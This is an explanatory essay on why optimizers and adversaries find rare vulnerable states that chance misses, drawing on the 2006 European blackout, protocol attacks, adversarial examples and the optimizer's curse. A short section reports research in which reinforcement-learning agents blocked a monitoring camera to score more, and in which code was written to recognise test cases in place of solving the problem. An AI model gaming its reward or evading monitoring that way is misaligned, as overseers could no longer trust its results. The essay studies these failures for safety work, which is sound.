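# Why optimization finds vulnerable states that random errors almost never hit

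## Three ways a system can reach a dangerous state

Complex systems such as power grids, computer networks and trained neural networks can take on an enormous number of configurations. In a few of them, one wrong action does great damage. According to an argument that began in computer security and has since spread to AI safety, random errors almost never reach these configurations because they are so rare, while a search process can reach them quickly. The search may be carried out by an attacker who wants to cause damage, or by a program that picks whatever scores best on some measure other than damage.

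### One switch at Landesbergen

On the evening of 4 November 2006, E.ON Netz, which ran part of the high-voltage grid in northern Germany, switched off both circuits of a 380-kilovolt line so that a shipyard could move a ship down the river Ems. It had done this several times in earlier years. The power moved to other lines, including the one from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which took on more than 600 extra megawatts. By 22:07 the current on that line had passed the warning level of 1,795 amperes at the Wehrendorf end, where relays would automatically disconnect the line at 2,100 amperes.

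The dispatchers tried to relieve the line by joining two busbars in the Landesbergen substation. Busbars are the conductors to which a substation's lines connect, and joining two of them changes the routes that current can take. The dispatchers acted in a hurry and did not run a load-flow calculation, which simulates how much current each line will carry. They expected the current on the line to fall by about 80 amperes, but it rose by 67, according to *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, from the inquiry by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators. Two seconds after the switching, the relays disconnected the line. Other lines then overloaded and disconnected in turn, and within about 18 seconds the European grid had split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power. The investigators found that neither extraordinary weather nor a technical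 failure was behind it.

A *state* is one complete configuration of a system, including the inputs and actions applied to it. For a power grid, this means every switch position, line current and relay setting at a given moment. A *vulnerable state* is one in which a small further action or fault causes large damage. The same line outage on the Ems had been harmless before because the rest of the state was different. A *cascade* is a sequence in which one component's failure causes others to fail. ENTSO-E, the body that now represents Europe's grid operators, found another cascade in the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when voltage rose fast and generators disconnected one after another (ENTSO-E, 2026).

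*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines an "alert state" that is similar to the vulnerable state. In an alert state, the grid is within its limits, but at least one fault from a prepared list would be more than the available countermeasures could handle. Because the definition depends on that list, a grid can be vulnerable and still count as normal if the list omits a dangerous switching action.

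Three different processes could have joined those busbars. A *random error* is a fault or mistake whose location does not depend on how much damage it will do, such as a faulty control circuit that closes a switch in some substation. Operators plan for the loss of any single element, so the grid usually withstands such a fault. To cause the 2006 blackout, the fault would have had to occur at this substation during the half hour when the line had almost no margin.

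An *optimizer* is any process that compares options and keeps those that score higher on some measure, and an *adversary* is an optimizer that scores options by the damage they cause. The line's relays were set to 3,000 amperes at Landesbergen and 2,100 at Wehrendorf. An adversary who knew this could have waited for the Ems outage and then looked for the switch that would push the current past the lower setting.

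An *indifferent optimizer* pursues a score that gives damage no weight of its own. Power grid controllers are realistic candidates. Operators increasingly optimize the layout of their substations to relieve congestion, and *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) points out that no person can compare thousands of possible layouts in real time when the grid may need a new one every 15 minutes. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that the central measure in Grid2Op, a simulation environment for such controllers, is the loading of each line relative to its limit. That ratio is a *proxy*, the measurable score an optimizer pursues in place of what its designer wants, here a grid that stays up.

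A controller with an accurate simulation would have done better than the dispatchers because it would have predicted the rise in current. Problems arise when the proxy omits something. E.ON Netz's table of limits allowed 2,550 amperes on the line for up to an hour, and by the company's account its dispatchers did not know about the lower relay setting at the far end. The neighbouring operator, RWE, maintained that it had passed the figure on. If a controller had used that table, a layout that relieved two other lines by sending 2,150 amperes through this one would have appeared safe, at 84 percent of the limit, but the relays at Wehrendorf would have disconnected the line.

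The real dispatchers are hard to classify. Their mistake was not random in the sense above, because they intervened at Landesbergen in response to the strain on the grid there. They were closer to an indifferent optimizer with a poor model, since they chose an action they expected to reduce the current, but it increased the current. Anyone who counts all human mistakes in accident records as random will therefore overstate how often random errors reach vulnerable states.

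### The argument and its premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Vulnerable states make up a very small share of the states a system can be in.
2. Random errors land without regard to damage, so they hit vulnerable states only about as often as that share suggests.
3. A search uses information about the system (a simulation, a score after each attempt, a copy of the design) to decide which options to try and which to keep.
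4. A search can therefore reach, in a manageable number of attempts, states that chance would probably miss for the whole life of the system.

This argument is sufficient for an adversary with good enough information. For an indifferent optimizer, a better score could lead away from danger as easily as toward it, so the argument also needs the premise that vulnerable states are more common among the options that score highest on the proxy than among options in general. The imagined controller with the wrong table meets that condition because its score treats the range between 2,100 and 2,550 amperes as spare capacity when it is dangerous. If the same controller had the true limit, the condition would fail, at least for this line.

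The premises about chance are idealizations too. Real faults cluster, and the Commission's regulation has a separate term, "exceptional contingency", for several simultaneous faults with a common cause. A storm that brings down two parallel lines does not select for damage, but the two failures are far from independent. The share of vulnerable states is not fixed either. UCTE noted that cross-border trade and wind power had led operators to run the grid closer and closer to its limits. A power market is itself an indifferent optimizer, because it moves electricity according to price, and the pressure it puts on the grid also leaves less margin for random faults.

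*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, names two things that affect how far one machine-learning system gets in searching for ways to exploit another: computing power, and information about the target, which can range from a rough idea of its design to full access to its code. The searcher doesn't need much intelligence to use either. The essay observes that the "adversary" may in practice be stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to improve its score. If a second system provides the first one's training score, every error in the second is a possible source of reward for the first, which makes their relationship adversarial even though nobody intends harm.

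### Murphy's computer and Satan's

The contrast between blind faults and chosen ones comes from *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995). The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers prove who they are and agree on secret keys. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after they were published. Anderson and Needham attributed this to the opponent, who can alter messages at will. Designing for such a network amounts to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this programming Satan's computer and contrasted it with the more common problem of programming Murphy's, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will.

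Bruce Schneier's foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001) contrasts Murphy's computer, which is subject to random errors and mistakes, with Satan's computer, which has an intelligent adversary trying to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

One of their examples is a protocol that Needham himself had published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Alice and Bob each send the other a random number, encrypted so that only the recipient can read it, and each proves their identity by sending the other's number back. Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe found the following attack:

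- Alice opens an ordinary session with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts the opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and passes it on as if Alice had sent it to Bob.
- Bob replies with Alice's number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read this reply, so he forwards it to her.
- Alice takes it for Charlie's answer, decrypts it and returns Bob's number to Charlie, who can now read it.
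- Charlie sends the number to Bob, and Bob accepts him as Alice.

Every message in the attack is well formed. Noise on the line would have garbled a message and ended the session, and it is hard to imagine random faults decrypting one message, re-encrypting it for a different person and relaying the reply. The fix was to include the parties' names in the messages.

Anderson and Needham's main design lesson from cases like this one was the explicitness principle. A message should state who it concerns, what kind of message it is and that it is fresh, and designers should write down their goals, their starting assumptions and any property of the algorithm that an attacker could use. They recommended using formal logic, which had exposed many flaws, alongside rules of thumb drawn from past failures, but did not claim that either was complete. In their experience, much of the benefit of logic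 came from having to write the protocol down precisely, which usually made a bug obvious. They also suggested that assuming the computer is "thoroughly wicked" might help engineers who build fault-tolerant systems, even when they don't expect an attacker.

The same paper reports that surveys of banking systems and utility meters found that most real security failures came from opportunistic use of design and management blunders, not sophisticated attacks. One prepayment electricity meter protected the value stored in its tokens but not the tariff, so a token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour would run the meter almost forever. Finding this flaw took very little search. When a system has many weak points, whether an attacker searches at all matters more than how cleverly they search.

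The two computers differ most in testing. Developers build most software by trying it and fixing what breaks, but Schneier writes in *Why Computers Are Insecure* that Satan's computer is hard to test. Tests that resemble ordinary use mostly reach ordinary states, so they give a fair estimate of how often random faults will cause trouble but little information about what a search would find.

*AI safety mindset*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, applies the lesson to optimizers that are not meant to be adversaries. Designers must still ask whether such a system has some unexpected way to get more of whatever it maximizes, and answering that requires much the same scrutiny as defending against an attacker. In the essay's example, a space probe's software would crash if the seven other planets lined up. A word-processor company might reasonably leave such a bug until a customer complains, but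 the essay argues that engineers should fix it in a system whose failure would be catastrophic, because the exotic case shows that the design is wrong. It also argues that engineers should not run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded, even if they expect it to find nothing, a rule with no close counterpart in security work.

### Why a short horizon is enough

Discussions of dangerous optimizers often assume an agent with plans that stretch far into the future. The argument does not need one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out the difference for reinforcement learning, the method that trains an agent by rewarding its actions. Ordinary training favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximizes

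r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. Myopic training drops the second term, and the agent picks the action with the highest r(s, a) alone. It no longer has any reason to prepare for later gains, but it still ranks the available actions and takes the top one. If the top one is rare and harmful, and r does not register the harm, the agent takes it all the same.

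Their work at Google DeepMind also shows what a short horizon does prevent. In a toy grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and the task ended once a camera saw a box go in. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both. Fully myopic agents did not, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward. In a programming task, however, the agent could take a harmful shortcut in a single step by writing code that recognized the expected test cases and returned the right outputs without solving the problem. The researchers say their method cannot stop this, but that single-step failures are often easier to detect and prevent.

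A short horizon limits which vulnerable states an optimizer can create, but it does much less to keep the optimizer from acting badly in a vulnerable state that something else created. In 2006 the ship, the wind and the day's power trades had already made the grid vulnerable. A controller that ranked only the next switching action, and retained no information after 15 minutes, could still have chosen the wrong action.

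### What the evidence has to settle

Only evidence from a particular system can show whether the argument holds for it, and the answer may well differ between a grid, a neural network and a piece of software.

- How rare are the vulnerable states? If one state in a hundred is vulnerable, random errors will find them without help, and search adds little.
- How good is the search? A searcher with no useful information about the system is only drawing at random, however many options it compares.
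- Does the score point toward damage? For an adversary it does by definition. For an indifferent optimizer somebody has to show it, because many proxies will be neutral and some will steer away from danger.
- How is damage distributed? If the worst failures cost only a few times as much as typical ones, a process that reaches them slightly more often is a modest problem. If they cost thousands of times as much, a handful of hits can outweigh all the ordinary failures put together.

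## Theory: how rarely chance hits a small target and what lets search find it

Suppose that vulnerable states make up a share p of the states that random errors produce, and that each error lands independently of the others. One error misses with probability 1 − p, and N errors all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which for small p is very close to 1 − exp(−pN). While N is far below 1/p, the chance is roughly pN, so a hundred tries at a one-in-a-million target succeed about one time in ten thousand. The break-even point lies around N = 1/p, where the chance of a hit reaches 63 percent. At three times that number it reaches 95 percent.

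The more often a system makes random errors, the less it is protected by the rarity of a vulnerable state. If each error has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting that state, a machine that makes one error a day will take 2.7 million years on average to hit it. A system that makes a billion independent errors a day will hit it about once a day, and has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through a week without a hit.

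The formula also limits what random testing can show. If N random tests all pass, p could still be as high as about 3/N, because at that rate all N tests would pass about one time in twenty. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which a neural network learned to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. It made no errors in 10 million random samples, which is evidence only that its error rate was below about three in ten million. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong, so some points had to be misclassified, and anyone who could determine the axes could work out where those points were.

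### Forty switches

A machine with 40 on/off switches has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible combinations. If only one is dangerous and someone sets all 40 switches by coin toss once a second, the dangerous combination will take about 35,000 years on average to come up.

With a meter that shows how many switches are in their dangerous position, a searcher can set the switches one at a time. The searcher takes a reading with the switches in any arrangement, then flips the first switch, leaving it in the new position if the reading goes up and returning it to the old one if the reading goes down. The searcher then does the same with the next switch. After 39 switches, the searcher can tell from the count whether the last one needs flipping, so the search takes 40 tests including the starting reading, or 40 seconds.

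Suppose the meter is replaced with a lamp that lights only for the dangerous combination. The searcher still wants to find that combination and can still compare results and keep the best, but this doesn't help because the lamp stays dark on every test before the last. The searcher can shorten the search only by never repeating a combination, which cuts the average to about 17,000 years. Picking out one combination in 2^40 takes 40 bits of information. Each flip with the meter supplies about one bit, while each lamp test supplies about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits on average.

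The speed therefore comes from usable structure, meaning anything that lets the result of one test narrow down where to look next. Optimization without it gives little advantage. Where such structure exists, the gap between chance and search widens quickly as the system grows, because each further switch doubles the wait for a random hit but adds only one test to an informed search. With 60 switches, the wait for a random hit is 37 billion years, while a search using the meter takes one minute.

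The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If five safeguards each fail independently one time in a thousand, all five fail together one time in 10^15. That probability doesn't apply to an adversary, who has to defeat all five but doesn't have to wait for them to fail by chance.

Whether structure leads a search to the dangerous state also depends on which direction the search follows. Suppose a controller's score rises with every switch that is in its safe position. An adversary who knows this follows the score downward and reaches the dangerous combination in about 40 tests. An optimizer that maximizes the score without regard to danger ends at the combination farthest from the dangerous one, so it is safer than a machine whose switches move at random.

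### Gradients, blueprints and separate parts

Real systems rarely have a meter on the front, but they often have something equivalent.

In neural networks, the gradient guides the search. It lists how fast the score would change with a small change in each input. Training needs a similar list for the network's internal parameters, so designers build networks whose gradients are easy to compute. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the same calculation, applied to the pixels of an image, shows how to change the picture so that the network gets it wrong. A gradient is more useful than the meter on the switches because one calculation covers every input at once.

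Some problems can be solved in parts. If the 40 switches sit on four panels of ten, and each panel has a lamp that lights when all ten of its switches are in the dangerous position, a searcher can solve one panel at a time. Each panel has 1,024 combinations, so the whole search takes at most 4,096 tests, or a little over an hour. Two panels of twenty would take up to 24 days, so even rough feedback about partial success removes most of the 35,000 years.

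A readable description can make testing unnecessary. With the machine's wiring diagram, an attacker might work out the dangerous combination on paper and set it on the first try, but this can be hard. If the diagram is written as a logical formula, the attacker must find true-or-false values that make the formula true. Each added variable doubles the number of combinations, so 100 variables allow about 1.27 × 10^30 (Infobae, *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática*, 2026). Shortcuts exist, but the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture from the late 1990s, held that the running time for the hardest formulas must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

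An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the hypothesis on 16 October 2026, and a day later there was a version of the disproof that a computer can check line by line. An Anthropic model also disproved it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Search can therefore solve even the hardest formulas faster than the hypothesis allowed, although a running time that grows more slowly than an exponential can still be impractically long for a large formula. A searcher who has only the lamp, and no formula to read, still has 2^40 combinations to try.

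In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies to search over a finite set of states. If every possible way of assigning scores to the states is given equal weight, any two search procedures that never test the same state twice do equally well on average after any given number of tests. Under this weighting, the scores already seen carry no information about the untested states, so it makes no difference which one the searcher tests next.

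The theorem concerns an average over all assignments, so one search method may still be far better than another on any particular machine. It also doesn't apply to a searcher who can read the design. Nearly all the assignments in that average belong to systems nobody could build. For 40 switches and a lamp, there are 2^(2^40) possible tables of which combinations light it. Designs that fit into a million bits of text cover fewer than 2^1,000,001 of those tables, a tiny fraction. Everything that engineers build has a design of manageable length and so has some kind of structure.

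A problem can have structure that a searcher cannot use. A good cipher has a short public description, but cryptographers design it so that a key with 39 of its 40 bits right decrypts a message into nonsense, just as any other wrong key does. The searcher can tell whether a key is right but cannot tell how close a wrong one is.

### Chosen and random pushes in many dimensions

Images, sensor readings and line loadings are long lists of numbers, and geometry largely explains why chosen changes to them have an advantage over random ones. Suppose a system has d inputs and a score that is a weighted sum of them, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Someone changes the inputs by a total length e, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

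A chosen push of length e changes each input in proportion to its weight. Because the squared weights sum to 1, the score moves by e, which is the most any push of that length can move it.

We can rotate the axes so that one points along the weights. A random push then changes the score by its component along that axis. The squares of all d components add up to e², and because all directions are equally likely, each square is e²/d on average. The score therefore typically moves by e/√d. With 10,000 inputs, a random push moves the score by about e/100, a hundredth as far as a chosen push of the same length. The chance that it moves the score even half as far as the chosen push is below 10^−540.

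An attacker with only partial knowledge of the weights can still do much better than chance. If all the weights have equal size and the attacker guesses 60 percent of their signs correctly, the push achieves a fifth of the full effect, which is still 20 times the effect of a random push.

The same picture connects how often a system errs under noise with how close its nearest error is. Let the errors be everything beyond a flat boundary at distance D from the current input, and add independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each input. Only the part of the noise that points at the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many inputs there are. The error rate is the chance that a bell-curve variable exceeds D/σ. Solving for the distance gives

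D = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1 percent, D is 2.33σ. The typical length of the noise is σ√d, which grows with the number of inputs while D stays where it is.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work this out for small colour images, which have 3,072 inputs. With σ = 0.1, the noise has a typical length of 5.54 and the nearest error is only 0.23 away. With three inputs, the same noise would have a length of about 0.17 and would usually fall short of the boundary. For 3,072 inputs, other error rates give:

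| Error rate under noise | Distance to nearest error | As a share of typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 2.3% |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 5.6% |
| one in a million | 4.75σ | 8.6% |
| one in a billion | 6.00σ | 10.8% |

If the rate of random errors falls ten-million-fold, from 1 percent to one in a billion, the distance to the nearest error grows by less than a factor of three. An engineer who tests only with random noise would therefore see a large improvement that an attacker would hardly notice.

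The distance from the original input to the nearest error depends heavily on the boundary being flat. Suppose instead that the errors are all the points farther than 5.71 from the original image. Noise with σ = 0.1 still produces errors about 1 percent of the time, but the nearest error is now 5.71 away instead of 0.23. The distance from the *noisy* images to the nearest error depends much less on the boundary's shape. Ford and colleagues use a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that for any set of errors with a given rate below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(error rate) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, since it makes the typical distance to an error as large as possible. In the curved example, the typical noisy image is about 5.54 from the original and so only about 0.17 from an error, compared with 0.23 for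 a flat boundary. The real image classifiers they measured came close to the flat prediction.

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves similar results for a simple model in which two classes of points fill two balls of radius 1, with a flat boundary midway between their centres. Suppose the boundary is 0.05 from each centre, so that the balls overlap almost entirely, and each point has 196,608 coordinates, the size of a typical colour photograph in this research. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so almost every point is about 0.05 from the boundary and on the correct side. The paper's bounds then imply that a chosen push of length 0.06 is enough to cause more than 99.99 percent of points to be misclassified, while a random push drawn from a ball of radius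 2.5 causes a misclassification at most about twice in a billion tries. The gradient gives the shortest way across the boundary. A push that carries one point well past the boundary also works on most other points of its class, so an attacker can search once and reuse the result.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise detects such weaknesses inefficiently, whereas Ford and colleagues recommend testing with noise. They disagree less than they seem to, because they scale the noise differently. Sutton and colleagues keep its total length fixed as the number of inputs grows, so each input changes less, whereas Ford and colleagues let the total length grow by keeping the noise per input fixed. To cross a flat boundary in 1 percent of tries with 3,072 inputs, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the chosen push. Testing with noise of that size can show how far away the boundary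 is, provided the boundary stays roughly flat over the whole distance.

### Rare among which errors

All these numbers depend on p, which is a share of the errors that actually occur. Engineers often estimate p as a share of all possible states instead, and that estimate can be off by many orders of magnitude.

Suppose the dangerous combination of the 40 switches is "all off", which is one of 1.1 trillion possible combinations. A loss of power turns everything off at once, so if one error in a thousand is a loss of power, then p is one in a thousand. The chance also depends on the starting point, because most real errors are small departures from whatever the system was doing, such as a single switch in the wrong position. If normal operation differs from the dangerous combination by one switch, a random flip hits it one time in 40. If it differs by twenty, single flips never reach it unless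 they accumulate. On the evening of the 2006 blackout, the Landesbergen substation was one switching action away from a cascade.

Common causes are the largest source of error in calculations that multiply small probabilities. In the earlier example, five safeguards each fail one time in a thousand. If one in twenty of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all five, such as a flood or a shared software bug, they fail together about once in 20,000 occasions rather than once in 10^15.

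When successive errors depend on each other, the average number of hits is still pN, but the hits arrive in bursts with longer quiet periods between them. A faulty sensor that sends the same wrong value a million times, for example, has made only one draw. If the one-in-a-billion state came up in bursts of a hundred, the system that makes a billion errors a day would hit it on roughly one day in a hundred, and an operator could easily take the quiet months as proof of safety.

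The number of errors a search finds also depends on which states count as possible. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained networks on an artificial image task where they could tell exactly which images were realistic. When they limited the attack to realistic images, 90 percent of the errors it had found disappeared. For a system that will only receive realistic images, the count from the unrestricted attack overstates the danger, but an attacker who controls the pixels can also use unrealistic images.

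The mathematician Alan Edelman similarly warned against treating random matrices, tables of numbers drawn by chance, as typical matrices. The matrices that arise in practice have structure that random ones almost never show. Spielman and Teng (2001) quote his warning in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* because it undermined the usual explanation of why the simplex algorithm works so well.

### When a little noise removes the worst cases

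The algorithm is the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947 for linear programming. A linear program asks for the values of d variables that maximize a weighted sum while satisfying n linear inequalities. Businesses use linear programming to plan deliveries and production. The inequalities enclose a many-sided solid, and if a best solution exists, there is normally one at a corner. The method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the sum, and a "pivot rule" determines which edge to take.

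In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Sophie Huiberts, who studies the method, said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), "It has always run fast, and nobody’s seen it not be fast." Yet in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a distorted cube on which Dantzig's original rule visits every corner. With 40 variables, the cube has 2^40 corners, or about 1.1 trillion, as in the switch example. Researchers have since constructed similarly slow examples for almost every major pivot rule.

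Here damage means running time, and the traps are the vulnerable states. Earlier mathematicians had proved that the method is fast on average over random inputs, but real problems look nothing like random inputs, so the proofs left open whether the traps were rare among real ones. Spielman and Teng measured something in between. If C(x) is the running time on input x, and g is bell-curve noise added to every number in the input, then:

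- worst-case complexity is the maximum over x of C(x);
- average-case complexity is the mean of C(x) over random x;
- smoothed complexity is the maximum over x of the mean of C(x + σg), with σ scaled to the size of the numbers in x.

In smoothed analysis, an opponent picks the worst input available, and then noise of size σ shifts it. Smoothed complexity approaches worst-case complexity as σ approaches zero, and becomes average-case complexity when σ is large enough for the noise to outweigh the input. In a short survey also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng compare smoothed complexity to plotting the running time over all inputs, blurring the plot, and taking the highest remaining peak.

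For a version of the simplex method, they proved that this peak grows only polynomially in the problem's size and 1/σ. The first bound on the number of steps, about d^55 n^86 σ^−30, was a theoretical breakthrough but useless for predicting actual step counts. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced it to about d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) σ^(−1/2), so making the noise a hundred times smaller raises the bound only tenfold. They also proved that no simplex method can do much better in its dependence on σ.

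If the mean running time is low in the neighbourhood of every input, slow inputs can make up only a small fraction of any neighbourhood. At most one perturbed input in a hundred can take more than a hundred times the local mean. Bach and Huiberts describe the slow inputs as depending on very brittle small-scale structure, which noise in the last few digits destroys. Most real data come from measurements and forecasts, so they usually contain some such noise. The explanation is incomplete because real problems also contain many exact zeros, which measurement noise doesn't change.

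Better pivot rules cannot remove the traps altogether. For decades researchers hoped that a path of polynomial length always joins any two corners, a claim known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reported that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof in November 2026. On some solids every path along the edges between certain corners is long, so no pivot rule can guarantee a short one. The same release contained an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps has a polynomial bound that does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Finding such an algorithm was the other of the field's two big open problems, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. An input that traps the simplex method therefore need not trap a different algorithm, so changing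 the method can remove the vulnerability.

Noise protects only against targets that are narrow compared with the noise. Suppose an adversary sets all 40 switches to the dangerous combination, and each switch then has a 5 percent chance of flipping by accident. The combination survives 13 percent of the time. If the danger depended on only five of the switches, it would survive 77 percent of the time. Noise protects even less when the errors lie behind a flat boundary and fill half of the space. If an attacker pushes an image 2σ past that boundary, a tiny distance compared with the length of the noise, the image is still misclassified 98 percent of the time after the noise is added.

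The order of events also matters. In smoothed analysis, the opponent chooses an input before noise is added. If an attacker can see the noisy input before choosing, or wait for the grid's morning fluctuations and then choose a switch, the noise doesn't disrupt that choice.

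## Theory: why an optimizer that seeks no damage can still cause it

Unlike an adversary, an indifferent optimizer doesn't look for vulnerable states, but it can still end up near them, partly because its top-scoring option is a biased sample. That option's score is usually too high, and the option often lies outside the range where anyone has checked the score. These facts are not enough to predict damage without a further premise about where the hazards are.

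### The best-looking option is usually overrated

Suppose a grid operator uses simulation to compare ten substation layouts that are in fact equally good. Each estimate is off by a random amount, as often too high as too low, so the layout with the highest estimate is the one with the most favorable error. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

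If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winning option's estimated value exceeds its true value by 0.85σ on average with three options and by 1.54σ with ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these figures from Smith and Winkler's paper. With 1,000 options the excess is 3.24σ, and with a million it is 4.86σ. Picking the best of n options has a *selection strength* of log2(n) bits, so ten options amount to 3.3 bits and 1,000 to about 10. The excess grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of bits.

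The proof takes two steps. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, and let c be the option the operator chooses and b the one that is truly best. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left inequality holds because b's true value is at least as high as c's, and the right one holds because c's estimate is at least as high as b's. The estimate for any fixed option is unbiased, so the last expression averages zero. The average of the first expression therefore can't be negative. This result doesn't depend on bell-shaped distributions or equal true values.

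The curse is worst when all the options are equally good, because then only the errors determine which one is picked. When one option is clearly better than the rest, the operator usually picks it, and its estimate is nearly unbiased. The effect fades more slowly as the gaps between options grow than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options, each better than the next by one σ, they originally reported an average excess of 0.22σ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54σ in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, after finding an error in their simulation. Errors that all the options share don't change the ranking. A wrong forecast of total demand, for instance, might raise every layout's estimate by the same amount, which would add nothing to the curse.

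In this simple form, the curse makes the operator expect too much but doesn't lead to a worse choice. The ten layouts were equally good, and if they had differed, the one with the highest estimate would still have been the best bet. The curse can lead to a worse choice when some estimates are much less certain than others. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One is labeled 50, which is exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by about 20 either way, and the highest of them is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so whoever takes the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 holds. Estimates tend to be least certain for options unlike anything tried before, so a search that ignores uncertainty will lean toward unfamiliar options.

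### Correcting the estimate does not always improve the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and to combine it, by Bayes' rule, with what the decision maker expected beforehand. If true values are spread around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the estimation error has standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V − m).

When τ and σ are equal, this correction halves each estimate's distance from the mean. The best of 1,000 options then has an estimate about 4.6σ above the mean and a corrected value about 2.3σ above it, which matches its true value on average. A decision maker who ranks options by corrected values avoids the curse.

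The correction assumes that the decision maker knows how true values are distributed, how large each error is and how the errors are related. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions would come from, and Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all under selection. A modest mistake can bring back much of the problem. If the errors in the last example are really twice as large as the analyst believes, the best of 1,000 options has a corrected value 3.6σ above the average, but its true value is only 1.4σ above.

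Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model proposed four rewrites. The program scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than on the other 600. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

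Hu and Tang also describe a case in which the curse does harm. In their runs, once the model had made its first improvement, only 4 to 39 percent of later proposals were better than the instruction they would replace. If every proposal makes performance worse by the same amount and each round uses fresh questions, some proposals will still look good by luck. The loop will accept them and record each one as a gain while true performance falls. Such a decline appeared in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered study, so it is mathematically possible but not yet a regular finding.

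Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. But none of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did better over a whole run than keeping whichever instruction scored higher.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

The usual defence against the winner's curse is to choose with one set of data and evaluate with another. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this can fail even when the model is accurate. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one for employment. The standard method fits a model to past placements, picks the assignment with the best predicted outcome and then uses predictions to evaluate it. The estimated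 gain was around 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent reported in published studies of real refugee matching.

Bastani and colleagues attribute the error to bias as well as luck. Statistical models that guard against overfitting pull their predictions toward zero where data are scarce. Most historical placements are of familiar kinds, so the bias across them is small and the model passes every test of accuracy. The optimizer then recommends placements that were rare in the past, where the bias can be large. A second model, trained on separate data, has the same bias in the same places, so it confirms the error. The simulation does not show that refugee matching is useless. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique privately, one of the original teams established gains using a method that does not rely on such predictions.

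Here the optimizer has reached extreme states where the score no longer tracks the goal as it does in ordinary states. Scott Garrabrant calls this *extremal Goodhart* in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The name comes from economist Charles Goodhart's law that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Among ordinary people, taller players tend to be better, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.

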